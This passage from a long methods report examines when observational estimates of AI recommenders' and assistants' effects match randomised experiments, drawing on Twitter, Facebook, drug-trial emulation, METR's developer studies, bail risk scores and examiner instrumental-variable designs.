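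The best-known early test fell short of the first condition. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group of a randomised job-training experiment with people from other sources, such as a national household survey. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) points out that most people in that survey had no use for a programme aimed at disadvantaged workers. In 2008 the psychologist William Shadish and colleagues made the broader complaint, repeated in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017), that many such tests "confound assignment method with other study features".

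The experimental benchmark also has sampling error. In the agency, its standard error is about 3.7 points, so the test could detect an error of 13 points but would probably miss one of 3. Analysts who already know the benchmark can also keep adjusting their estimates until they match it. Later methods reproduce LaLonde's experimental result, but they came after that result was widely known.

The main alternative is simulation, which lets researchers know the true effect exactly, as *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark* (2020) notes. But they also have to invent the selection process, as PRAIM's researchers did.

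### Four tests on Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested four Twitter features that users could switch off. Twitter had run a randomised experiment on each. The control group never had the feature, while the treatment group had it by default and between 1% and 10% of them opted out.

| Feature | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Phone notifications chosen by an algorithm | Minutes on Twitter |
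| Email notifications chosen by an algorithm | Minutes on Twitter |
| A timeline ranked by an algorithm instead of by date | Minutes on the timeline |
| A filter that hides low-quality notifications | Times a user blocked a stranger who had mentioned them |

Milli and colleagues calculated the benchmark by dividing the effect of offering the feature by the share of people who kept it. Because so few people opted out, this raises the figure by at most 11%. They calculated the observational estimate by comparing people in the treatment group who kept the feature with those who switched it off. Both estimates cover the same period and the same pool of users, so the test is unusually fair.

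The timeline experiment is a partial exception, because its analysis included only people who used one type of timeline throughout. Nobody in the control group could see the ranked timeline, so this rule presumably removed switchers only from the treatment group and may have slightly compromised the randomisation.

They tried the naive comparison, exact matching on three characteristics, and regression and inverse probability weighting on twelve. The twelve included the account's age, its numbers of posts and followers, and several privacy settings. In the three tests that measured time, the experiments showed that personalisation increased the time people spent, but all four methods estimated a decrease. For the filter, the methods correctly estimated a reduction in blocking, but it was 2.5 to 5 times the reduction the experiment found, so selection bias made up 60% to 80% of each estimate.

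### Why balanced groups still gave wrong answers

After weighting, the groups' averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on almost all the characteristics. Analysts commonly check balance this way and generally accept differences below that threshold.

The check covers only what the files record. In the agency, weighting on the clerk's labels can make the share of applications labelled hard 68% in both groups, so a table of the recorded characteristics would show perfect balance. But truly hard applications make up 80% of the consulted group and 36% of the weighted unconsulted group. That 44-point gap, multiplied by the 30-point difference in unadvised accuracy, gives the 13 points of remaining bias.

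Likewise, two Twitter accounts can have the same age and follower count even though one owner reads for hours a day and the other has lost interest. None of the twelve characteristics recorded how much time people had recently spent on Twitter. Milli and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure activity just before someone opted out, because people who never opted out have no opt-out date to measure from. They might have used activity from before the experiment instead, though this would be an imperfect substitute if people had already been using the feature or had already switched it off.

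The effects were probably also small compared with the differences between users. As an invented example, suppose all users would average 100 minutes a week without a feature, the feature adds 2 minutes for those who keep it, and the 5% who switch it off are heavy users who average 150. Those who keep it then average 99.4 minutes, so the naive comparison gives an effect of about −51 minutes. A method that removed 80% of the bias would still give −8.5 minutes.

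### Does free choice defeat adjustment in principle?

Milli and colleagues think the problem extends beyond their data, and call it a "Catch-22". Platforms give people control partly because no model adequately describes what each person wants. But adjustment works only if the analyst has accounted for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome, including those preferences. Someone who dislikes the ranked timeline is more likely to switch it off, and may then spend more time on Twitter because the experience has improved. Milli and colleagues concede that this is not a formal contradiction, and that designs such as instrumental variables can avoid the problem.

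The argument seems too strong as a general rule. An analyst needs only a record of whatever links the choice to the outcome, not a complete model of the person. PRAIM's radiologists surely had complicated preferences too, but a recorded tag captured one of their main reasons for changing viewer. The Twitter tests can't establish the argument either, because adjusting for a dozen facts about an account would probably fail even if adjusting for better records would succeed.

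The tests also don't show why the people who opted out were more active. They may have been heavy users who would have spent more time on Twitter under any setting. If so, adjusting for past use might have removed much of the bias. Or they may have become more active because they had found the setting that suited them, which past use would not predict. To tell which explanation is right, an experiment would have to make some people who wanted to opt out keep the feature, as in the compulsory arm of a preference trial.

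Adjustment might be easier for an optional recommender than for these features. Most people never change a default setting, so the few who do are an unusual comparison group for everyone else. The agency's officers, by contrast, decline advice on half their applications, and an analyst can compare applications decided by the same officer. Accuracy may also vary less between cases than screen time does between people. In the invented Twitter figures, the selection bias is 26 times the size of the effect. The agency's is only twice the size of the effect, but that is still enough to reverse the sign of the estimate.

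### Five thousand characteristics at Facebook

If the estimates at Twitter were wrong only because there was too little data about each user, more data should help. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had more than 5,000 variables for each user in 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, which covered 1,673 outcomes in total. The variables included the user's interests, recent activity, up to a month of earlier purchases or other responses to the advertiser, and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond to the advertisement.

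Users in the control groups never saw the advertisement. In the other groups a median of 77% did, and the researchers compared them with the users in the same groups who did not. One method stratified users by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, predicts who will see the advertisement and who will respond, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The researchers reported the results as lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raises the response rate among people who see it.

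| Median lift | Experiment | Propensity score | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the naive comparison did in about eight cases out of ten, and it removed at least half the bias in more than half of them. Its estimates were still several times too high, and about three-quarters differed significantly from the experimental result.

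*Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* classifies studies by whether they have a local comparison group, an earlier measurement of the outcome and other rich data. The Facebook study had all three, at least where the advertiser recorded responses before the campaign, so even the most sophisticated of the eight designs does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook runs an auction each time there is space for an advertisement, and the result depends on rival bids, remaining budgets and constantly updated predictions. Facebook did not keep most of this information, so the analysts lacked many of the facts that determined who saw each advertisement, even though they had thousands of other facts about each user. People who are online more are also more likely both to see an advertisement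 and to buy something online.

This failure differs from the Catch-22 because a computer, rather than the user, mostly determined who saw the advertisement. The company could in principle have logged the factors the computer used, though at great expense. An officer's private reasons for consulting a recommender are harder to log.

The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when fewer people saw the advertisement, probably because more users were left for comparison, but errors remained large even then.

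An earlier Facebook study, published in 2019, used 15 experiments with between 2 million and 150 million users each, according to slides by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016). In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, a preliminary draft covering 12 campaigns, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) found that the best-informed estimates matched the experiment in some campaigns, while other estimates were far too high or too low. They could not identify what kind of campaign led to which result, so an advertiser whose method had worked once would have had little reason to trust it the next time.

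### Drug trials and insurance records

Observational estimates have come closer to experimental results in medicine. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, they found patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered the plan before looking at outcomes by drug. These patients were not the trial participants, so these are looser tests than a within-study comparison.

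The correlation between the observational and trial results was 0.82. Of the 30 comparisons with a single pooled estimate, adjustment moved 21 closer to the trial's result and 8 further away. Among the 29 expressed as ratios, the median gap between the adjusted estimate and the trial's result was about 13%. At Facebook, the median error for final steps such as buying was 57 percentage points of lift. The two scales are roughly comparable, since a lift of 5% is a ratio of 1.05.

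Knowing a trial's result might have influenced how the researchers designed the matching study, so they also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives the results for the six with findings so far. A ratio below 1 favours the first treatment in each comparison.

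| Trial | Unadjusted | Adjusted prediction | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

SOUL tested semaglutide tablets for people with diabetes at high risk of heart disease. The unadjusted estimate from the records was that the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 46%. Adjustment reduced that to 15%, and the trial found 14%. The closeness of the match was partly luck, because the prediction's interval ran from 0.73 to 1.00. The PRONOUNCE match is weak evidence because the trial stopped early and its interval, 0.59 to 2.79, was wide enough to include almost any prediction. The predictions for GRADE and COBRRA-VTE were clearly wrong.

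Some of the disagreements arose because the trial and the insurance data measured different effects. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, found a ratio of 0.85, while the insurance data gave 1.13, a significant result in the opposite direction. Trial participants had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they joined, which can cause a temporary deterioration. Patients in ordinary care had no such interruption.

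In the 16 comparisons where Wang and Schneeweiss could closely reproduce the trial's design, the correlation was 0.93, against 0.53 in the other 16. Heyard, Held and colleagues also emphasise design in their study of the same project, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (2023). But Wang and Schneeweiss devised their classification after the main analysis, and the overall correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying trials they removed. COBRRA-VTE also counted as a close reproduction, but the prediction did not match the trial's result.

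Trials can disagree too. Two trials of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, with almost identical designs, found ratios of 0.68 for clots in the deep veins and 1.12 for clots in the lungs. The insurance data gave 0.75 and 0.67. The second estimate is far from the trial's 1.12, but the trial's result was itself imprecise, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.68.

Broader reviews of medical research are reassuring mainly about averages. *Randomized controlled trials*, an article on evidence in vascular surgery, cites a 2014 Cochrane review of 1,583 meta-analyses that found little evidence of a difference between observational and randomised results. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) likewise found no significant average difference for drugs, but substantial variation between studies. In Wang and Schneeweiss's data, the average difference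 was close to zero, but individual pairs could differ by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An organisation evaluating one recommender gets only one estimate, which could be well off even if errors cancel out across hundreds of studies.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Part of medicine's advantage comes from how researchers chose the tests. Wang and Schneeweiss picked trials whose main confounders appeared in the insurance data and whose patients they could match well, whereas Gordon and colleagues took a random selection of large advertising experiments. Observational estimates would presumably have done better in advertising too if the campaigns had been chosen for being easy to analyse.

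The drug studies also had better comparison groups. Most compared people starting one drug with people starting another for the same condition, so everyone had seen a doctor and filled a prescription. This removed many differences between the groups before any statistical adjustment. It worked less well when different kinds of patient took the two drugs. To replicate the diabetes trial SAVOR-TIMI, the researchers had to replace the placebo group with people taking a much cheaper class of drug, and they expected the groups to differ in wealth, which insurance claims don't record. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.81, while the trial found 1.00.

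The agency could use this design by comparing applications on which officers consulted the recommender with applications on which they asked a colleague. Officers wanted help with both, so the two groups should be closer in difficulty than consulted and unconsulted applications are. The result would measure the recommender's advantage over a colleague, not over no advice.

The kind of information in the records mattered more than the amount. Doctors choose drugs partly because of a patient's age, diagnoses and other medicines, and insurance claims include all of these. Facebook had far more information about each person but less about what determined whether that person saw an ad. The size of the true effect also mattered. A bias that would barely change the conclusion about a drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks can multiply the apparent benefit of an advertisement that raises sales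 by 5%.

An observational estimate can also agree with a trial by accident. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that chance, bias and differences in design might cancel out. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes newer tests that look for disagreement within subgroups. These tests would catch a method that overstated the benefit on easy applications and understated it on hard ones.

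### Tests of AI assistance

The Medicare drug-plan trial measured the error of a naive comparison for an actual recommender and found 17 points of selection bias in plan switching. Several recent experiments on AI assistance could be used for a similar check. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews studies that randomised access to AI but let participants decide how to use it. In one, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Those who engaged with the AI's help retained more of what they learned than those who delegated the work to it.

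The loss from having access to the AI is an experimental result, but the difference between the two styles of use is observational. Participants chose their own style, and better or more motivated learners may have chosen to engage. To check the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign styles of use to a further group, then compare the effect of an assigned style with the apparent effect of a chosen one.

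An organisation can check its adjusted estimate by locking the recommender for a small random share of cases. If the estimate agrees with the experiment, the organisation has some reason to use the same adjustment in offices that can't run one, and if it doesn't, the organisation at least knows the size of the error. Wang and Schneeweiss propose a version of this for drugs, in which researchers benchmark a method against a completed trial, apply it to a new question, and use the error from the benchmark to calibrate the new estimate.

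Calibration assumes that the bias carries over from one setting to another, which the Duke-Margolis slides call an "untestable assumption". With the clerk's labels, the agency's adjusted estimate was 13.2 points too low. A second office with the same applications and faulty labels might consult the recommender on half of each kind of application. It would then have no selection bias, and its adjusted estimate of +7.5 would be correct. Adding the first office's 13.2-point correction would wrongly raise that estimate to +20.7.

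## Why can self-selection survive randomisation?

Randomisation makes two groups comparable at the moment of assignment. People may still choose which cases enter the experiment beforehand and which they finish afterwards, and advice on one case may change how they decide the next. Any of these problems can make the experiment's result misleading and a poor benchmark for other methods.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into the first two problems when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first experiment, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports its results from 57 developers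 and more than 800 tasks.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. A rough calculation that treats the two results as independent puts the change from +19% to −18% at a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. But six of the original developers did not return. If AI had slowed those six the most, the average would have improved without them even with the same tools.

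### Tasks that never entered the experiment

Developers had to describe each task before they learned whether they could use AI on it. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part because joining meant doing half their submitted work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept that condition.

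If officers withhold tasks before assignment, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but the result describes only those tasks. Suppose the invented agency asks its officers to nominate applications for its trial, and they keep back half of the hard ones. The trial then covers 1,000 easy applications and 500 hard ones. Offering the recommender raises accuracy by 3.3 points on these, compared with 4.5 on the full caseload. Dividing by the consultation rate, now 40%, gives an estimated effect of consulting the recommender of 8.3 points instead of 9. The division accounts for officers who decline to use the recommender when it is offered, but not for applications that nobody nominated.

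Leaving out even a few long tasks can greatly change the measured time saving. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours each without AI. If AI saves 18 hours on the long task and 6% on the short ones, it roughly halves the total time, from 38 hours to about 19. An experiment without the long task would find a saving of only 6%.

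The agency could prevent this by drawing applications at random from its whole queue instead of asking for nominations. METR had no such queue, because its participants were independent developers who decided what to work on.

### Would the missing tasks show larger gains?

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, because the developers who stayed out expected the most from AI, and the tasks left out were those where developers expected it to help most. It also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller.

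This inference holds only if people expect more from AI on the tasks where it helps more. Developers in the first experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026). If they overestimated the saving by the same amount on every task, they would still withhold the tasks on which AI helped most, so optimism alone would not reverse the inference. The inference would fail if they were most mistaken about the tasks they withheld, for example because an agent's work on a large task looked finished but took days to repair.

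Developers had predicted how long each submitted task would take with and without AI, which allows a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an analyst writing as TFD (2026) found that AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This fits METR's reasoning, but it is weak evidence. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty of the estimates.

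TFD also estimates how large the speedup might be if half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data. It assumes that the missing developers gained about as much as the developer with the largest estimated gain in the data, 25%, and that the missing tasks had larger gains too. This gives an overall speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in the data. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, but the true speedup could still be higher, because a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2 would be far outside the range it used.

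People may also avoid working without AI because it is unpleasant, whether or not it is slower. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers withheld tasks mainly because they disliked working without AI, AI might save only an average amount of time on the missing tasks. The pay cut could even have biased the estimate upwards. Developers with the best-paid alternatives had the most reason to leave, and if they were also the experts whom AI helped least, those who stayed would gain more from AI than developers in general. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that high expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, with lower pay as a likely contributor.

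Even if the missing tasks had larger time savings, they may not have been worth much more. Some developers said they had started attempting different kinds of work because agents were good at it. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in 2 hours instead of 20, but the dashboard is worth only 3 hours of the researcher's usual work. AI has saved 18 hours on the task, but the net gain is worth only one hour, because the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

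METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the experimental method "now unreliable" but still concludes that recent models speed developers up substantially. That conclusion has weaker support than the judgement about the method, because the raw estimates are compatible with no speedup. The case for a substantial speedup depends largely on what developers said about the work they kept out of the experiment.

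### Tasks dropped after assignment

Some developers in METR's study were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they could not use AI on it. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. Leaving these tasks unfinished damages the comparison more than withholding tasks before randomisation, because it removes tasks from one group and leaves similar ones in the other.

In the agency's trial, officers were right on 79.5% of the 1,000 applications where they were offered the recommender and 75% of the 1,000 where it was locked. If they abandoned 200 of the 500 hard applications in the locked group, they would be right on 450 of the 500 easy ones and 180 of the 300 remaining hard ones, or 78.75% overall. The apparent effect of offering the recommender would fall from 4.5 percentage points to 0.75. If they abandoned 200 easy applications in the locked group instead, accuracy there would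 fall to 71.25% and the apparent effect would rise to 8.25 points.

When the outcome is time, a helpful tool can appear harmful if people drop the longest tasks in the group without it. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and AI saves 20% on all of them. If the developer finishes every task, the averages are 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. If the developer gives up on half of the long tasks in the group without AI, that group's average falls to 4.7 hours, and AI seems to slow the work slightly.

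METR's analysis probably removes part of this bias. As TFD reconstructs it, the regression adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. This helps if they abandon tasks they expected to be long, but not if they abandon tasks that turn out harder than expected, because a hard task that someone abandons has the same forecast as an easier one that someone finishes.

The agency could reassign each abandoned application to another officer, keep the recommender locked, and count the result in the group the application was randomly assigned to. Every application would then have an outcome. This is harder with open-source work, because few other people may know the project well enough to take over.

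Even the tasks that METR's developers finished were not always comparable. Some said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Others found it hard to record their time on a task when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

### METR's alternatives

METR has proposed several other ways to measure productivity. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept a period without AI. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, though they could still refuse to join, and the result might not apply to their usual work. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But developers who accept working without AI on half of their tasks may refuse to do so on all of them, so METR expects selection among developers to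 get worse.

The remaining proposals don't involve experiments on people. METR plans to observe how developers use AI, to write better survey questions, and to test agents working on tasks alone. Records of use alone don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. A study by Amy Deng, listed in METR's *Notes*, sought an upper bound on productivity gains by examining 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with a coding agent.

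The newest result comes from a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

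This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, because everyone gets an AI model. Counting only active time also makes it easier to account for people who do other things while the model runs. However, the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another on a single task, so it can't replace the earlier comparison between AI and no AI. An organisation could use the same approach to compare a new recommender with its current one when staff would no longer accept working without a recommender.

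### When advice on one case changes the next

In the Dane County bail trial, one judge saw risk scores on even-numbered cases but not on odd-numbered ones. Comparing the two sets of cases assumes that seeing a score on one case doesn't affect the decision on another. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore the scores if only half the defendants have them, but use them if every defendant does.

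Let J be the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that conflicts with their own view. In one of Raji and Liu's models, it depends on how often the judge has seen scores so far:

J = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score).

As an invented example, suppose that b is 0.2, a is 0.6, and following every recommendation would raise the rate of cash bail by 10 percentage points. If the judge sees scores in half of the cases, J settles at 0.5 and the scores raise the rate by 5 points in those cases. If the judge sees them in every case, J rises to 0.8 and the effect to 8 points. A trial that randomises cases would therefore understate the effect of full adoption by 3 points.

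The error can also go the other way. A judge may be willing to act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, so that

J = b − a × (share of earlier cases with a visible high-risk score).

If b is 0.5, a is 0.4 and half of all defendants are rated high-risk, showing scores in half of the cases gives J = 0.4 and an effect of 4 points. Showing them in every case gives J = 0.3 and an effect of 3 points. In a third model, the judge learns of the algorithm's mistakes and trusts it less with each one.

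Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate other ways of assigning scores to judges. Under the first model, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the model assumed, so the results show how much carry-over could matter, but they don't establish that it occurred in the real trial.

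The researchers who ran that trial tested for carry-over and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not detect this kind of carry-over, because it measured only the effects of the order in which the judge saw cases with and without scores, while the overall proportion stayed the same. After 1,000 cases, one more score changes the judge's average exposure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The judge's behaviour would have settled by then, so reordering the cases would reveal almost nothing, even if that behaviour had settled at a different level from the one full adoption would produce.

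In these models, decisions on cases without scores stay the same, but experience with AI can affect unaided work too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. A second trial, with 667 people, screened participants for ability and gave the control group a similar sidebar. The chatbot group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

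Officers in an agency might not react like this, because they are experienced and a recommender gives them advice on a decision, not a worked answer on request. If they did, a trial that randomised applications would overstate the benefit. Suppose that having advice on half of their applications raised officers' accuracy on that half from 75% to 79.5% but lowered it to 72% on the locked half. The measured gain would be 7.5 points, although accuracy on the offered applications had risen by only 4.5 points. If officers instead learned from the advice and reached 77% on the locked applications, the measured gain would be only 2.5 points.

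### Randomising cases, people or sites

An experiment can avoid carry-over between one person's cases by randomising people, so that some always have advice and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi found that this design and one that randomises individual decisions were both common in the trials they reviewed. They show that when researchers randomise individual decisions, a simple comparison of advised and unadvised decisions is biased if each earlier exposure to advice pushes later outcomes in the same direction.

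Randomising people measures the overall effect of regular advice but doesn't show how that effect develops. For this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have advice, some never have it, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. Another agency with carry-over might find the following in the sixth month:

| Officers' access to advice | Accuracy in month 6 |
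|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| Every month | 80% |
| For the first time this month | 83% |
| Every month until this one | 72% |

Advice adds 8 points when officers first receive it, but 3 of those points disappear with repeated use, so regular advice adds 5. Officers who lose access do 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that their own skills have declined. The figures don't show why the benefit fades. Officers may have begun to accept bad advice, or to ignore good advice, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

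The design needs many officers. A trial with 12 monthly periods has 24 patterns of access, so it needs at least 24 officers to put one in each, and far more for precise estimates. If the agency wants to know only the overall effect, a plain comparison between officers with and without advice uses its staff more efficiently. As an alternative, Raji and Liu suggest varying the proportion of cases on which each judge sees scores. Comparing judges at different proportions would show whether the effect changes with exposure.

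Precision is the main argument for randomising cases. If the agency randomises its 2,000 applications individually, the 4.5-point effect of offering the recommender has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If it instead randomises 20 officers who handle 100 applications each, and their underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error rises to about 3.3 points. If the officers work at four sites whose accuracy also varies, with a standard deviation of 3 points, randomising sites raises the standard error to about 4.5 points, as large as the effect itself. There are also only six ways to choose two sites out of four, so even if both sites with the recommender did better than both sites without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in six.

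Randomising sites can reduce selection by individuals if managers enrol all staff and take outcomes from routine records. But managers still choose whether their site joins, and those who volunteer may be unusually enthusiastic. Staff also know from the start whether their site has the recommender. If they decide which cases to include, they can choose differently at sites with the recommender than at sites without it, so the organisation should fix the inclusion rules before it assigns the sites.

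The strongest reason to randomise whole sites is that one person's use of a tool may affect colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software companies that adopted AI coding agents at different times. Adoption increased lines of code by 30%, but completed work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Other engineers have to check new code before the company uses it, and after adoption these reviews took longer and more often led to revisions.

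An experiment that randomised developers within such a company could fail to count this review time as an effect of AI. Developers without AI would spend part of their day reviewing the extra code from colleagues who had it. This would reduce their own output and make AI look more useful to the company than it was. Randomising whole companies, or teams that review only their own code, would count the extra review time in the group with AI.

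## What can serve as an instrument when nothing was randomised?

An agency that never ran an experiment may still have records of something outside the officers' control that changed how often they consulted the recommender. If this factor affected their decisions in no other way, the analyst can use it in place of a randomised offer and calculate the same ratio. But the analyst has to use knowledge of how the organisation works to argue that the groups are comparable, and that argument may be wrong.

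### Officers with different habits

Suppose a rota sends each application to the next free officer. Half the officers consult the recommender on 70% of their applications and are right on 80.25% of them. The other half consult it on 30% and are right on 77.25%. Dividing the 3-point gap in accuracy by the 0.4 difference in consultation rates gives an effect of 7.5 points.

This estimate covers the applications on which an officer who consults the recommender often would open the recommendation and one who consults it rarely would not. Here the officers' consultation rates differ by 40 points on both easy and hard applications, so the estimate equals the average effect over all cases. If the rates differed only on hard applications, the estimate would be 10 points.

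Economists call this an examiner or leniency design, and they have mostly used it to study the consequences of official decisions. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) illustrates it with patents. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so the examiner a startup happens to get affects its chance of a patent. The outcome is how inventive the startup is afterwards, which an examiner probably can't influence except by approving or refusing the application.

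Consulting a recommender is a harder case because the officer who consults it also makes the decision that the analyst grades. Any difference in skill between frequent and infrequent consulters therefore affects accuracy directly. If the frequent consulters would be 2 points more accurate without advice, the recommender's true effect is (3 − 2) / 0.4 = 2.5 points. If they would be 2 points less accurate, it is (3 + 2) / 0.4 = 12.5 points.

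Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest checking for such side effects by treating other things the examiner might change, such as the speed of the review, as outcomes. If the agency's examiners who often consult the recommender also spend longer on every application, the extra time may explain some of their accuracy. Records of their accuracy before the recommender was introduced would be even more informative, if the agency has them.

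### Why the comparison has to stay within a sector

A rota usually covers one department, not the whole agency. In the earlier example of a useless recommender, officers are right on 85% of retail applications and 65% of construction applications. If retail makes up 60% of the frequent consulters' work and 40% of the others', the frequent consulters are right 77% of the time and the others 73%. Dividing that 4-point gap by 0.4 gives an estimated effect of 10 points. Comparing officers within retail and within construction gives the correct estimate of zero.

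The US patent office first sends each application to an art unit, a group of specialists in the relevant technology. Many units then assign the application to an examiner by the last digit of its serial number, and others give it to the first available examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compared examiners only within the same unit and year, using 32,514 first-time applications from startups.

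They also checked whether lenient examiners had received better applications. They found no significant difference at the 5% level for seven of eight characteristics recorded beforehand. Applicants' venture capital funding, for example, had a coefficient of −0.024 with a standard error of 0.035. The agency could run the same check on the size of each claim or the recommender's stored confidence. This would test whether the rota distributed applications fairly, but not whether the officers were equally skilled.

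### Many officers with few cases each

An analyst has to estimate each officer's habits from the logs, and chance can make identical habits look different. Suppose two officers both consult the recommender on 20% of easy applications and 80% of hard ones. By chance, the first receives eight hard applications and two easy ones, while the second receives two hard and eight easy. The first consults on about seven of the ten and the second on about three. The first also makes more mistakes, because the applications were harder. Treating the two consultation rates as different habits would bring back the selection bias that the instrument was meant to remove.

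This is one form of the weak instrument problem. Two-stage least squares, a common method, retains roughly the naive bias divided by the expected value of a statistic called F. F compares the differences between officers' consultation rates with those that chance alone would produce, and it averages about 1 when the officers' habits are identical. If the naive comparison is 18 points too low, an F of 3 leaves an error of about 6 points and an F of 10 leaves about 1.8. This is why a popular rule is that F should exceed 10.

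Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend UJIVE, a method that estimates an officer's habits for each application from that officer's other applications, relative to colleagues in the same sector. This prevents an application's own difficulty from influencing the estimate used for it. In the patent data, the two-stage estimates fell between the naive estimates and the UJIVE estimates. The two-stage standard errors were only about a quarter to a third as large as UJIVE's, which made the more biased two-stage method look much more precise.

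UJIVE can't make up for a lack of information in the data. With 1,000 applications in each group, the agency's estimate of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the groups consulted on 52% and 48% of applications instead of 70% and 30%, the standard error would be about 46 points, and a skill difference of only 0.2 points between the groups would move the estimate by 5 points.

Ordinary confidence intervals can be unreliable when the instrument is this weak. A safer procedure is to propose an effect, such as 7.5 points, subtract it from the outcome of every consulted application, and test whether the adjusted outcomes differ between the groups. If they do, the analyst rejects that value. After repeating this for other values, the analyst forms the confidence interval from those not rejected. It may be so wide that it excludes almost no values.

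### Officers who disagree about when to consult

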